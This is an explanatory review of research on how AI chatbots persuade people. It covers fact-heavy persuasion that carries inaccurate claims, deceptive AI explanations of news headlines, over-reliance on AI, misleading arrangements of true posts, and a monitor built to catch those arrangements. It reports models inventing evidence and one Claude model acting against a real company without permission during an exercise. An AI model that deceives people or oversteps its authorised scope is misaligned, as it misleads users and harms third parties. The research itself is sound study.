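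The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. When they told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved opinions by 8.3 points. When they told it to provide lots of facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6. No other strategy beat the basic instruction by more than 1.4 points, including storytelling, which asked for personal experiences and compelling narratives. Two well-known techniques, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out her views before arguing (deep canvassing), did worse than the basic instruction.

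Strategies that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Since the researchers assigned the strategies at random, this is better evidence than comparing conversations that happened to contain many or few facts. But telling a model to use facts probably changes other things besides the number of claims it makes.

Persuasiveness cannot depend only on the number of claims. In *Just the Facts*, the AI that kept its replies short made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26 and was no less persuasive. If each claim were worth 0.3 points, it should have lost about 2.5 points, but the margin of error rules out a loss of more than 1.5. Extra claims may matter less when there are already many, or finding the right claim may matter more than the number made.

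Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, and had the chatbot choose from at least 12 replies and send the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models and made the smaller one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained further, moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August version, slightly more than the researchers would expect from building a model with a hundred times as much computing power.

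The most persuasive models were less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate when the instructions called for facts and 78% when they called for something else. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained an average of 22 claims, about seven of them inaccurate (30%). The average conversation across the whole study had about six claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

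David Rand, who worked on the study, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model needing many facts eventually runs out of good ones. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same number of claims.

### How much personalisation adds

An AI can in principle fit its case to each listener, as the broker did with Pat and Oscar. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested three ways of doing this. The researchers gave models a participant's opinion and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included such details, or used the details to choose among possible replies. The last two methods also used the participant's age, education and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method ever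 added more than 1 point.

This comparison may understate the effect of tailoring an argument to the listener, because a model that started with no details about a participant could still learn her reasons from her replies and answer them. The experiment therefore shows only that knowing about someone in advance adds little, and answering her own points could still matter. In *Just the Facts*, every AI received the participant's reasons, including the one that sent a single message.

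Single messages allow a cleaner test of tailoring, because a generic message can't adapt to its reader. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans in which GPT-4 argued about immigration or about teachers' views in the classroom. Messages tailored to a participant's traits and beliefs were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. However, GPT-4 moved opinions by only 2.5 to 4 points in total, and the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a benefit from tailoring that was large relative to the total effect.

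Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from conversation either. But in the British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, possibly because 200 words leave room for only a few facts.

### Chatbots in three election campaigns

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* in December 2025, describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot for about six minutes in late summer 2024. The chatbot supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. People whose chatbot supported the candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate by roughly 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale.

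Accounts of the study disagree about which side moved more. Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, while *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris. The shift was about 10 points among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles who took part before their countries' 2025 elections. According to Science News, the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

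These chatbots relied mostly on politeness and evidence. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, points out that this is unsurprising, since Lin and colleagues had told them to make a respectful case based on arguments. In a better test, in Canada and Poland, the researchers stopped some chatbots from using factual claims. Costello and colleagues report that this made them far less persuasive. But a chatbot without facts also has little to build a causal explanation from, so this test doesn't separate the effect of facts from that of causal explanations either.

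Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). As in the bunking experiments, the chatbots made some inaccurate claims even when the researchers had told them to stay truthful. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

### AI against professional persuaders

If facts are what persuade, an AI should have an advantage over people because it can produce them much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of human persuaders. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, whom the researchers paid to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved British participants' opinions on political issues, compared with a neutral chat.

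| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |

The AI models, which were instructed to provide information, moved opinions by about 13 points. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants also rated it lower, especially on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned.

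Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Yet the slowed-down AI made 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who made about 5. The debaters must have had some other strength, though the study does not identify it.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied more on facts. This is weak evidence about stories, because it depends on self-reports and groups stories with two quite different techniques. It is even weaker evidence about causal explanations.

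AI also had an advantage when money was at stake. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI that explained what donations achieve gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

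### Whether persuasion by facts leads to warranted belief

Stafford sees these experiments as good news for human rationality, because evidence and arguments changed people's minds and psychological tricks added little. The debunking results support him. People who were about 80% confident in a conspiracy theory became less confident when they saw evidence against it, and they would have been wrong to ignore that evidence.

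The studies of political persuasion are less reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated with about the same amount of opinion change.

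A large number of claims can make people believe something more strongly than the evidence warrants, even if every claim is true. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that convinces a particular listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The researchers can't tell from their data which of these explains the effect.

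If people are persuaded by the number of claims, they are making a mistake, because 37 claims that one chatbot picked to support its side are weaker evidence than the testimony of 37 independent witnesses. How much excess belief this causes is unknown, because the experiments measured support for policies and candidates, where there is no agreed standard for how much belief is warranted.

Listeners may also turn a list of facts into a story themselves, as mock jurors did with scattered testimony. An AI could therefore persuade people through a causal story without telling one. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

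### Stories in online arguments

One large study did find a link between stories and persuasion. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, analysed 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015 on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters reply with a delta symbol to comments that change their minds. The researchers had seven students rate 620 texts for how much they resembled stories, then trained language models to rate the rest.

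A comment that was one standard deviation more story-like had 57% higher odds of earning a delta. Only about 1.1% of comments earned one, so this is a rise to about 1.8%. The link was strongest for comments that made readers curious about missing details.

Nobody assigned people to tell stories, so this is only a correlation. Writers may tell a story when they happen to have a relevant experience, and people may both tell more stories and change their minds more often on some topics. Nabhani and colleagues adjusted for comment length and differences between users, but not for topic or argument quality. Two earlier analyses of the same forum, which used cruder measures, found little connection between stories and success in persuading.

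A personal story can also be good evidence. In one example from the paper, a poster argued that "be yourself" is totally useless advice. Another user replied that he had tried to impress his dates by acting like someone else until several people gave him that advice, and the poster awarded a delta. A single case refutes the claim that the advice never helps, so the story may have worked because it was a counterexample.

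The study measures causal explanation no better than the AI experiments do. The closest feature is event sequencing, the degree to which a comment arranges events in time. An increase of one standard deviation in event sequencing was associated with only 6% higher odds of a delta. But a commenter can list events in order without saying that one caused another, or explain a cause without telling a story.

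## AI explanations for right and wrong answers

An experimenter can measure the effect of an explanation by keeping an AI's answer the same and changing only whether the AI explains it. If she also knows the right answer, she can check whether the explanation moved people towards the truth. The experiments on political opinions had no right answers to check against.

### True and false headlines

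*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 Americans each saw 20 news headlines, about half of them true. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read an AI's verdict on it and could then change their rating. About half the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw a short explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-3. The verdict was wrong about half the time, which participants learned only afterwards. The table shows how wrong verdicts affected the ratings, in points.

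| | False headlines that the AI called true | True headlines that the AI called false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Explaining a wrong verdict therefore made it a little over 40% more effective. The absolute figures probably exaggerate how far people moved from their first ratings. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that ratings were 14 percentage points less accurate after a deceptive explanation than before any feedback. If people had moved by the full amounts in the table, the drop would have been about 44 points. The figures probably compare ratings after wrong feedback with ratings after correct feedback.

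Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations were more novel or emotional. A simpler explanation may be the limited rating scale, as in the bunking experiments. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

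Many of the deceptive explanations worked by making false claims. One true headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland, and GPT-3 wrote that he had only visited troops in Germany. The extra effect of an explanation therefore comes partly from invented evidence. Few of the explanations gave a causal story.

The researchers also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be true too. A valid explanation of a wrong verdict always contains a falsehood, because a false conclusion cannot follow from true statements. An invalid one can consist entirely of true statements, which support the verdict only if the reader reads too much into them. For example, in one false headline, the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3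 supported the headline by describing a bus tour with a different name.

For false headlines, ratings were 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones, so invalid explanations added little to a verdict alone. For true headlines, invalid explanations were not reliably less effective. Danry and colleagues conclude that lessons in logic might protect people. But each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations also accompanied different headlines. One invalid explanation supported a story that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce, which many readers may have found hard to believe however the AI explained it.

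In a further analysis, GPT-4 estimated how likely the public would be to believe each statement in an explanation and to think it supported the verdict. Deceptive explanations moved beliefs more when their statements seemed to support the verdict. How true the statements seemed had no reliable effect. This fits the idea that people respond to how facts appear to connect, but the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and the estimates are imprecise.

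Another 610 people rated trivia, such as whether an aircraft's black box is black. Adding a deceptive explanation to the AI's wrong verdict had no reliable further effect. The verdict alone had a larger effect than it did for headlines, perhaps because people believed the AI on matters they knew little about and didn't much care about. Explanations may matter more when people have some reason to resist the AI's answer. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments with reasoning questions, conversations with an AI persuaded people much more than a hint that only named an answer.

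### Explanations that add no new facts

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, came closer to isolating over-reading, because their AI explained facts that participants could already see. They had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone had a high income. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction from the same facts. A quarter saw no explanation. The rest saw one that was neutral, persuasive, or full of propaganda and logical fallacies. The prediction for each person was the same regardless of the explanation's style.

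In one case, GPT-4o predicted that a 28-year-old executive who worked only 28 hours a week earned more than $108,000 a year. In the neutral explanation, it pointed out that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. In the persuasive one, it suggested that she might have a high hourly wage, and in the propaganda, it called her hours "a strategic choice". GPT-4o reconciled her short hours with its prediction by adding an assumption, like the storyteller who guessed that the treasurer feared an audit.

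Marusich and colleagues registered three hypotheses before the experiment, and none of them fully held.

| Measure | What they expected from more persuasive explanations | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people's decisions | Lower accuracy | No detectable effect of any explanation |
| Reliance, or how often people followed the AI | More reliance | More reliance with a neutral explanation than with none, but no further rise with persuasion |
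| Calibration, or how well confidence matched accuracy | Worse calibration | No detectable effect of any explanation |

Propaganda may have put people off. They took much longer to decide after reading it, and they followed the AI less often than people who had read a neutral explanation.

People relied more on the AI without becoming more accurate, which is odd because its predictions were right between 67% and 76% of the time. Suppose it is right 70% of the time. If explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong, they gain 7 points of accuracy from the right predictions and lose 3 from the wrong ones, for a net gain of 4. The gain disappears only if reliance on wrong predictions rises more than twice as much as reliance on right ones. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and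 in some cases more. However, with 80 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small gain.

These results suggest that an ordinary explanation can make people follow an AI more often without giving them new evidence or helping them notice its mistakes. They do not suggest that a more forceful story would make people follow it even more often. The AI was also defending predictions it had actually made, and a model trying to mislead people might choose different explanations.

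### What good calibration looks like

A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims she is 70% sure of are true. Over-reliance means depending on an AI more than its accuracy justifies. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how explanations can cause both poor calibration and over-reliance.

An AI answers 200 questions and gets 140 (70%) right. Its explanations are equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, and they leave users 85% sure of every answer. If users know nothing else about the questions, their warranted belief is 70%, so their excess belief is 15 percentage points. At 85% confidence, they expect 30 of the 200 answers to be wrong, but 60 are.

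If users learned the AI's track record and lowered their confidence to 70%, their excess belief would disappear, but they still couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Now suppose the AI's explanations are convincing only when it has good grounds for its answer. Users are 85% sure of 140 answers, of which 119 are right, and 35% sure of the other 60, of which 21 are right. The AI still gets 140 of the 200 right, but its users are well calibrated and can tell the stronger answers from the weaker ones. The table shows what happens if they act only on answers they are at least 80% sure of.

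| The AI's explanations | Answers users act on | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally convincing for every answer | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Convincing only when it has good grounds | 140 | 119 | 21 |

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge whether an AI's answer is right. Their 301 participants read AI answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users do not normally see. Participants overestimated the AI's accuracy when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

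Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers included expressions of doubt. Users made more accurate estimates and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI can therefore reduce excess belief without giving better answers. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. Users accustomed to more reliable answers may have had good reason to expect better.

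The same problem has come up in other settings. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with AI assistance had an average confidence above 0.6 out of 1 even when their judgments were wrong. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues found that explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, though the explanations were read by language models, not people.

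An experiment by Jones and colleagues produced a much larger gap than the one in the invented example. They had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. On the last question, which the student had been unsure about, the AI always argued against the student's answer, so it was right about half the time. The share of students who were right fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, on a scale where 0% appears to mean a toss-up. If so, they went from about 60% sure of their answers to 88% sure, though fewer than half of the final answers were right.

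### Detail and a confident tone

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested whether the detail and tone of an AI's response affect how much it changes people's beliefs. They had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading a response. Detailed responses contained at least two facts, two statistics and two sources, while brief ones contained one fact and one source. The tone was hedged (using words such as "might"), neutral, or emphatic (using words such as "undoubtedly").

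Detailed responses moved beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones did. The neutral tone was the most persuasive, although Wu and colleagues had expected the emphatic tone to be. Compared with the hedged tone, the neutral tone moved beliefs 5.8 points further and the emphatic tone 3.4 points further. The neutral tone also made people more likely to switch sides, but the emphatic tone did not reliably do so.

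A reasonable reader should be persuaded more by a response that contains more evidence, so the effect of detail is not necessarily a mistake. Tone is different because the researchers changed it without changing the facts. Doubtful wording is a good reason to believe an answer less if the AI uses it when it is more likely to be wrong, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, but here tone was unrelated to accuracy. On the factual claims, the share of correct judgments rose from 63% to 80%. The AI was always right about these claims, so hedging made people less likely to accept a correct answer. The study cannot show whether detail or a neutral tone would also have made wrong answers more convincing.

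Participants misread which side the AI had taken in about 10% of cases. They moved away from its actual position in 75% of these cases, compared with 13% of the others. People who seem to resist an AI's explanation may sometimes have misunderstood it.

### Feedback and checking

People can learn how much to trust an AI if they find out when it was wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. An AI that had always been right then persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the conversations alone did not lead people to trust the accurate AI more.

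Feedback protected students only partly. In the experiment with 123 students, an AI that had given four wrong answers in a row still persuaded 61% of students on the last question. These students had noticed that it was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to be making mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. The difference matters because an AI that makes honest mistakes may be reliable on another subject, while one told to mislead may be wrong wherever that suits the person who instructed it.

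Outside the laboratory, people often ask an AI about things they don't know and may never learn the right answer, though they could check its claims. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people, who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

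People trusted the false information more when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar found that this style made people less likely to think of the assistant as a mechanical system that lacks judgment. A conversational style is not evidence that a medical claim is true, so the added trust looks like excess belief, although it comes from the style of the answer and not from a causal story.

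The researchers gave some participants an icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to click it, while others could choose. The remaining participants had neither the icon nor the button. McVerry reports that the icon was not enough and that trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. Requiring the check avoids this problem because participants are assigned to it at random.

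Every answer in the experiment was false, so it could not show whether checking leaves people confident in accurate ones.

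## True statements arranged into a false account

Checking an AI's claims against evidence can expose a false one, such as the claim about ginger and cancer, but it does not help when every claim is true and the reader connects them wrongly. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He et al., 2026) gives an example from the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. An AI model read posts reporting that a police officer was present when the attack began and that he later died, and it concluded that he was the first victim. Both reports were true, but neither gave the order of the deaths. Someone who arranges true posts to produce that conclusion is paltering, though a reader can also reach it on their own.

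### Why checking each claim is not enough

Automated fact-checkers often split a text into small claims and compare each one with a source. The claims that the officer was present and that he died both pass this check. The fact-checker does not test the claim that he died first, because no post states it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no method that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into parts.

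Strict logic also misses this problem. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a man who "had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her". In logic, this is true if both things happened, in either order. Most readers will assume that the fight came first and helped cause the break-up, so the sentence misleads them if he had decided before the fight. Logic does better when a claim implies nothing beyond what it states. *SoK* describes a system for checking financial figures that accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92.

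In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested checkers on 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model write versions of each summary with the same events in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the reordered version, her outing with John comes first and seems to provoke the violence.

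A good checker should score a faithful summary higher than a reordered one. FactScore, which verifies claims one by one, did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind FactScore, did so 64% of the time when it judged the whole text at once, so splitting the text had removed useful information. Zheng and colleagues' own checker, which also compares the order of events with the source, reached only 65%. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

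### Fourteen models and 1,090 rumours

Hu and colleagues tested whether language models would draw unsupported conclusions from feeds of true posts about six news events from 2014 and 2015. Each feed suggested one of 1,090 rumours, but no post presented the rumour as established fact. A model first gave its account of what had happened, without seeing the rumour, and then judged whether the feed supported the rumour. Each of the 14 models did this five times per rumour.

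Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Across all the models, the rates ranged from 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. In one case, posts about a siege at a Sydney café mentioned a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Hu and colleagues also asked two small models to reason step by step, but this did not help. The two models' acceptance rates on the Charlie Hebdo rumours rose by 3 and 7 percentage points.

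Combining the verdicts or having another AI review them did not remove the problem either. Taking a majority vote of a model's five verdicts still led to acceptance of between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When another AI reviewed the feed along with the five reports, it accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

These rates don't measure excess belief. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so some may have been true. The researchers also asked whether the feed supported the rumour, and a post can make a claim more likely without proving it. For example, an officer who was there at the start is more likely to have been the first victim than one who arrived later. The models were wrong to treat such a possibility as settled.

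The models were also small or old by late 2026, and the most recent one was the least susceptible. But newer systems can make the same kind of mistake. Hu and colleagues cite a case Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which a Claude model took part in a cybersecurity exercise against a fictional company. The model inferred that a real company was part of the exercise because the names were similar and it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network, but neither fact showed that it had permission to attack.

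### A monitor that looks for direct support

A post can be influential because it is good evidence or because it invites a guess, so looking for the posts that sway a reader most may not reliably identify a misleading feed. In a separate test with six models, Hu and colleagues found that removing the most influential post reversed a model's acceptance in 15.5% of misleading feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But in invented worlds where the researchers knew all the facts, models responded to the posts in much the same way when the posts did prove the conclusion.

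The researchers therefore built a monitor that examines how each post supports a claim:

1. It classifies each post's relation to the claim. An AI model decides whether the post would establish the claim if accurate, merely suggests it, counts against it or has no bearing on it.
2. It withdraws the assumptions. Posts that merely suggest the claim need some further assumption to reach it, so the monitor stops counting them as support. They stay in the feed.
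3. It checks whether direct support remains, meaning at least one post that establishes the claim by itself.

The monitor raises an alarm if the feed strongly promotes the claim but no direct support remains. To measure promotion, it adds up the posts that establish or suggest the claim, subtracts those that count against it, and divides by half the number of posts. A result of 0.5 or more counts as strong.

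Hu and colleagues use the claim that an airport has closed as an example. Suppose a feed has six posts. Four describe delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers, one shows a plane taking off, and one is about something else. The promotion score is (4 − 1) ÷ 3, or 1, and no post establishes that the airport has closed, so the monitor raises the alarm. It would not raise the alarm if one of the four posts quoted an accurate official notice of the closure.

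Four models judged 158 rumours and 80 true claims with and without the monitor. An alarm came with a warning that no post established the claim, and the models could now also answer "uncertain". Accuracy was 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points higher with the monitor, depending on the model and on whether the feeds used real or invented names.

The scoring favoured cautious models, though. It counted "uncertain" as correct for a rumour and wrong for a true claim, so a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the models did best on feeds with invented names, where they scored 68% to 77%, so the gains may partly reflect a general reluctance to accept claims. Hu and colleagues also did not test the warning and the "uncertain" option separately.

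The alarm went off for 91% of the misleading feeds and 4% of ordinary feeds about the same events, but most of those ordinary feeds did little to promote the claim. When feeds promoted true claims as strongly as rumours, the monitor found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims and 6.3% of the rumours, so it would probably have raised the alarm for most of the true claims too.

The monitor works best for claims about a single fact, such as a death toll, because one post can settle them. A claim that a plane descended rapidly is harder to check because it takes two altitude readings from the same aircraft at known times, and neither reading shows a rapid descent by itself. The monitor would classify both readings as merely suggestive and withdraw them, even though together they prove the claim. The monitor found direct support for 40% of the true single-fact claims and 25% of the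 true claims that required interpretation, although there were only eight claims in the second group.

This limitation is serious for causal stories because they usually combine several facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better monitor, which they have not yet built, would list the premises a conclusion needs, trace each to its source and check every step between them.

### What carries over to human readers

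The readers in these experiments were models, so the acceptance rates don't measure how many people would believe the rumours. But people fill gaps in a similar way. According to *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, people who read that a karate champion hit a cinder block often infer that it broke, and such inferences can lead to false memories. The mock jurors who remembered reading things they had only inferred made the same kind of error.

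True but misleading reports can also do harm on a large scale. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* describes a study of stories that implied vaccines were harmful, such as one about a healthy young person who died after a vaccination. The researchers estimated that stories fact-checkers had not flagged lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged ones. A flagged story was more persuasive to those who saw it, but the unflagged stories had a larger total effect because far more people saw them.

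In *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), participants estimated how likely it was that each of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, in a task with known probabilities. Some clues named a suspect. Others were true details that were equally likely whoever was guilty, so they should not have changed anyone's estimate. People changed their estimates after 76% of these details. The average change across all of these details was 14 percentage points, compared with 5 points when a message told participants there was no new information.

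But the details led many participants back to exactly 50%, as if they had forgotten the earlier evidence, rather than to a false conclusion. This pattern best described 37% of those who read the details and 9% of those who read the messages. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that someone who benefits from doubt could exploit this effect without lying, and every detail would pass a fact-check. Their experiment shows that irrelevant truths can distort human beliefs, but it does not show that people assemble them into false accounts as readily as the models did.

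### When the reviewer has the same weakness

Chan and colleagues propose having an AI list the conclusions readers are likely to draw from a text, so that a fact-checker can test those too. In the Charlie Hebdo case, the list would include the claim that the officer died first, and the fact-checker would find no support for it.

*RCMN* (2026) reports that models can often work out what readers will conclude from a misleading message, even without the full evidence. They seem less reliable at identifying how the message misleads, especially when it leaves something out.

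*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) found a similar gap in six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. The models searched 50 news articles for nine features that can bias a reader, such as unsupported links between events. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model scored 0.69 for recognising which features an article contained, close to the 0.75 agreement between two trained people. For locating the passages responsible, the best score was 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the two people, and a reader can't easily check a warning that points to the wrong passage. The models often reacted to superficial signs. For example, they flagged a quoted expert as an appeal to authority even when the article cited the expert only as the source of a fact.

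An AI reviewer can also share the weakness it is supposed to catch. The reviewer in Hu and colleagues' experiment was one of the 14 models they tested, and it had accepted 77% of the rumours when it read the feeds itself. The five reports it received came from readers of the same feed, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges that chose the better of two answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

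equivalent number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The ten judges are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent votes, and that the best single judge outperformed the panel.

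Agreement between accurate judges is still some evidence that they are right. The majority vote of the three leading models was right 93% of the time, though this was hardly better than one model alone. These studies did not involve causal stories, and a misleading feed might make errors even more similar by pushing every reader towards the same conclusion. A record of when each victim died would be more useful for finding out whether the officer died first than another reader of the same posts.

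### Checking a story link by link

The following invented example shows how to check the connections in a story as well as its facts. Suppose that these four reports are true:

1. On Monday, staff at a factory rinsed a new cleaning fluid down the yard drain.
2. The yard drain empties into the river above a bridge.
3. On Wednesday, a warden found dead fish at the bridge.
4. On Friday, the factory closed.

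A storyteller can turn true statements into a false explanation. In one such story, a factory rinsed a new cleaning fluid down its drain, the fluid reached the river and killed the fish, and the factory closed to hide what it had done.

In the table, a link is stated if it appears in one report, inferred if several reports together give good grounds for it, and unsupported if it depends on a fact that is in none of the reports.

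| Link in the story | Grounds in the reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fluid went down the drain | Report 1 says so | Stated |
| The fluid reached the river | Reports 1 and 2 together, if the drain was working | Inferred |
| The fluid killed the fish | Only the timing and the place fit; nobody tested the fish or the water | Unsupported |
| The factory closed to hide what it had done | Report 4 gives no reason for the closure | Unsupported |

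A fact-checker who looked only at the four reports would find nothing wrong. Hu and colleagues' monitor would flag the last two links, but it could also flag the second link, because neither report establishes that link on its own.

An unsupported link may still be true. If tests found a deadly amount of the fluid in the fish, the third link would become a reasonable inference, but the factory's motive for closing would still be a guess.

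## AI outside the laboratory: search summaries and long conversations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told an AI what to argue or chose the posts it read. Outside the laboratory, people usually ask an AI questions because they want answers, and nobody has told it to persuade them. It can still give them a misleading explanation, whether in a few lines above search results or over weeks of conversation.

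### Google's summaries of two conspiracy theories

Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology tested the summaries that appear when people search for conspiracy theories. In *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam describe the results for two theories. The older one, "chemtrails", holds that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather or the climate. The newer one concerns 15-minute cities, a planning idea that would put everyday services close to people's homes. Believers think a global elite wants to use it to monitor and control residents.

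*Conspiracy Theories on Google* (Parker, 2026) tested AI search summaries with 65 queries about chemtrails and 53 about 15-minute cities, some in general language and others using phrases common among believers. A program in Sydney ran every query twice a day for a week in January 2026 and collected 1,342 summaries. The researchers examined a random sample of 80, half of them on each topic. None of the chemtrails summaries promoted the theory, but 5 of the 40 on 15-minute cities (12.5%) presented the conspiracy theory as one side of a legitimate debate.

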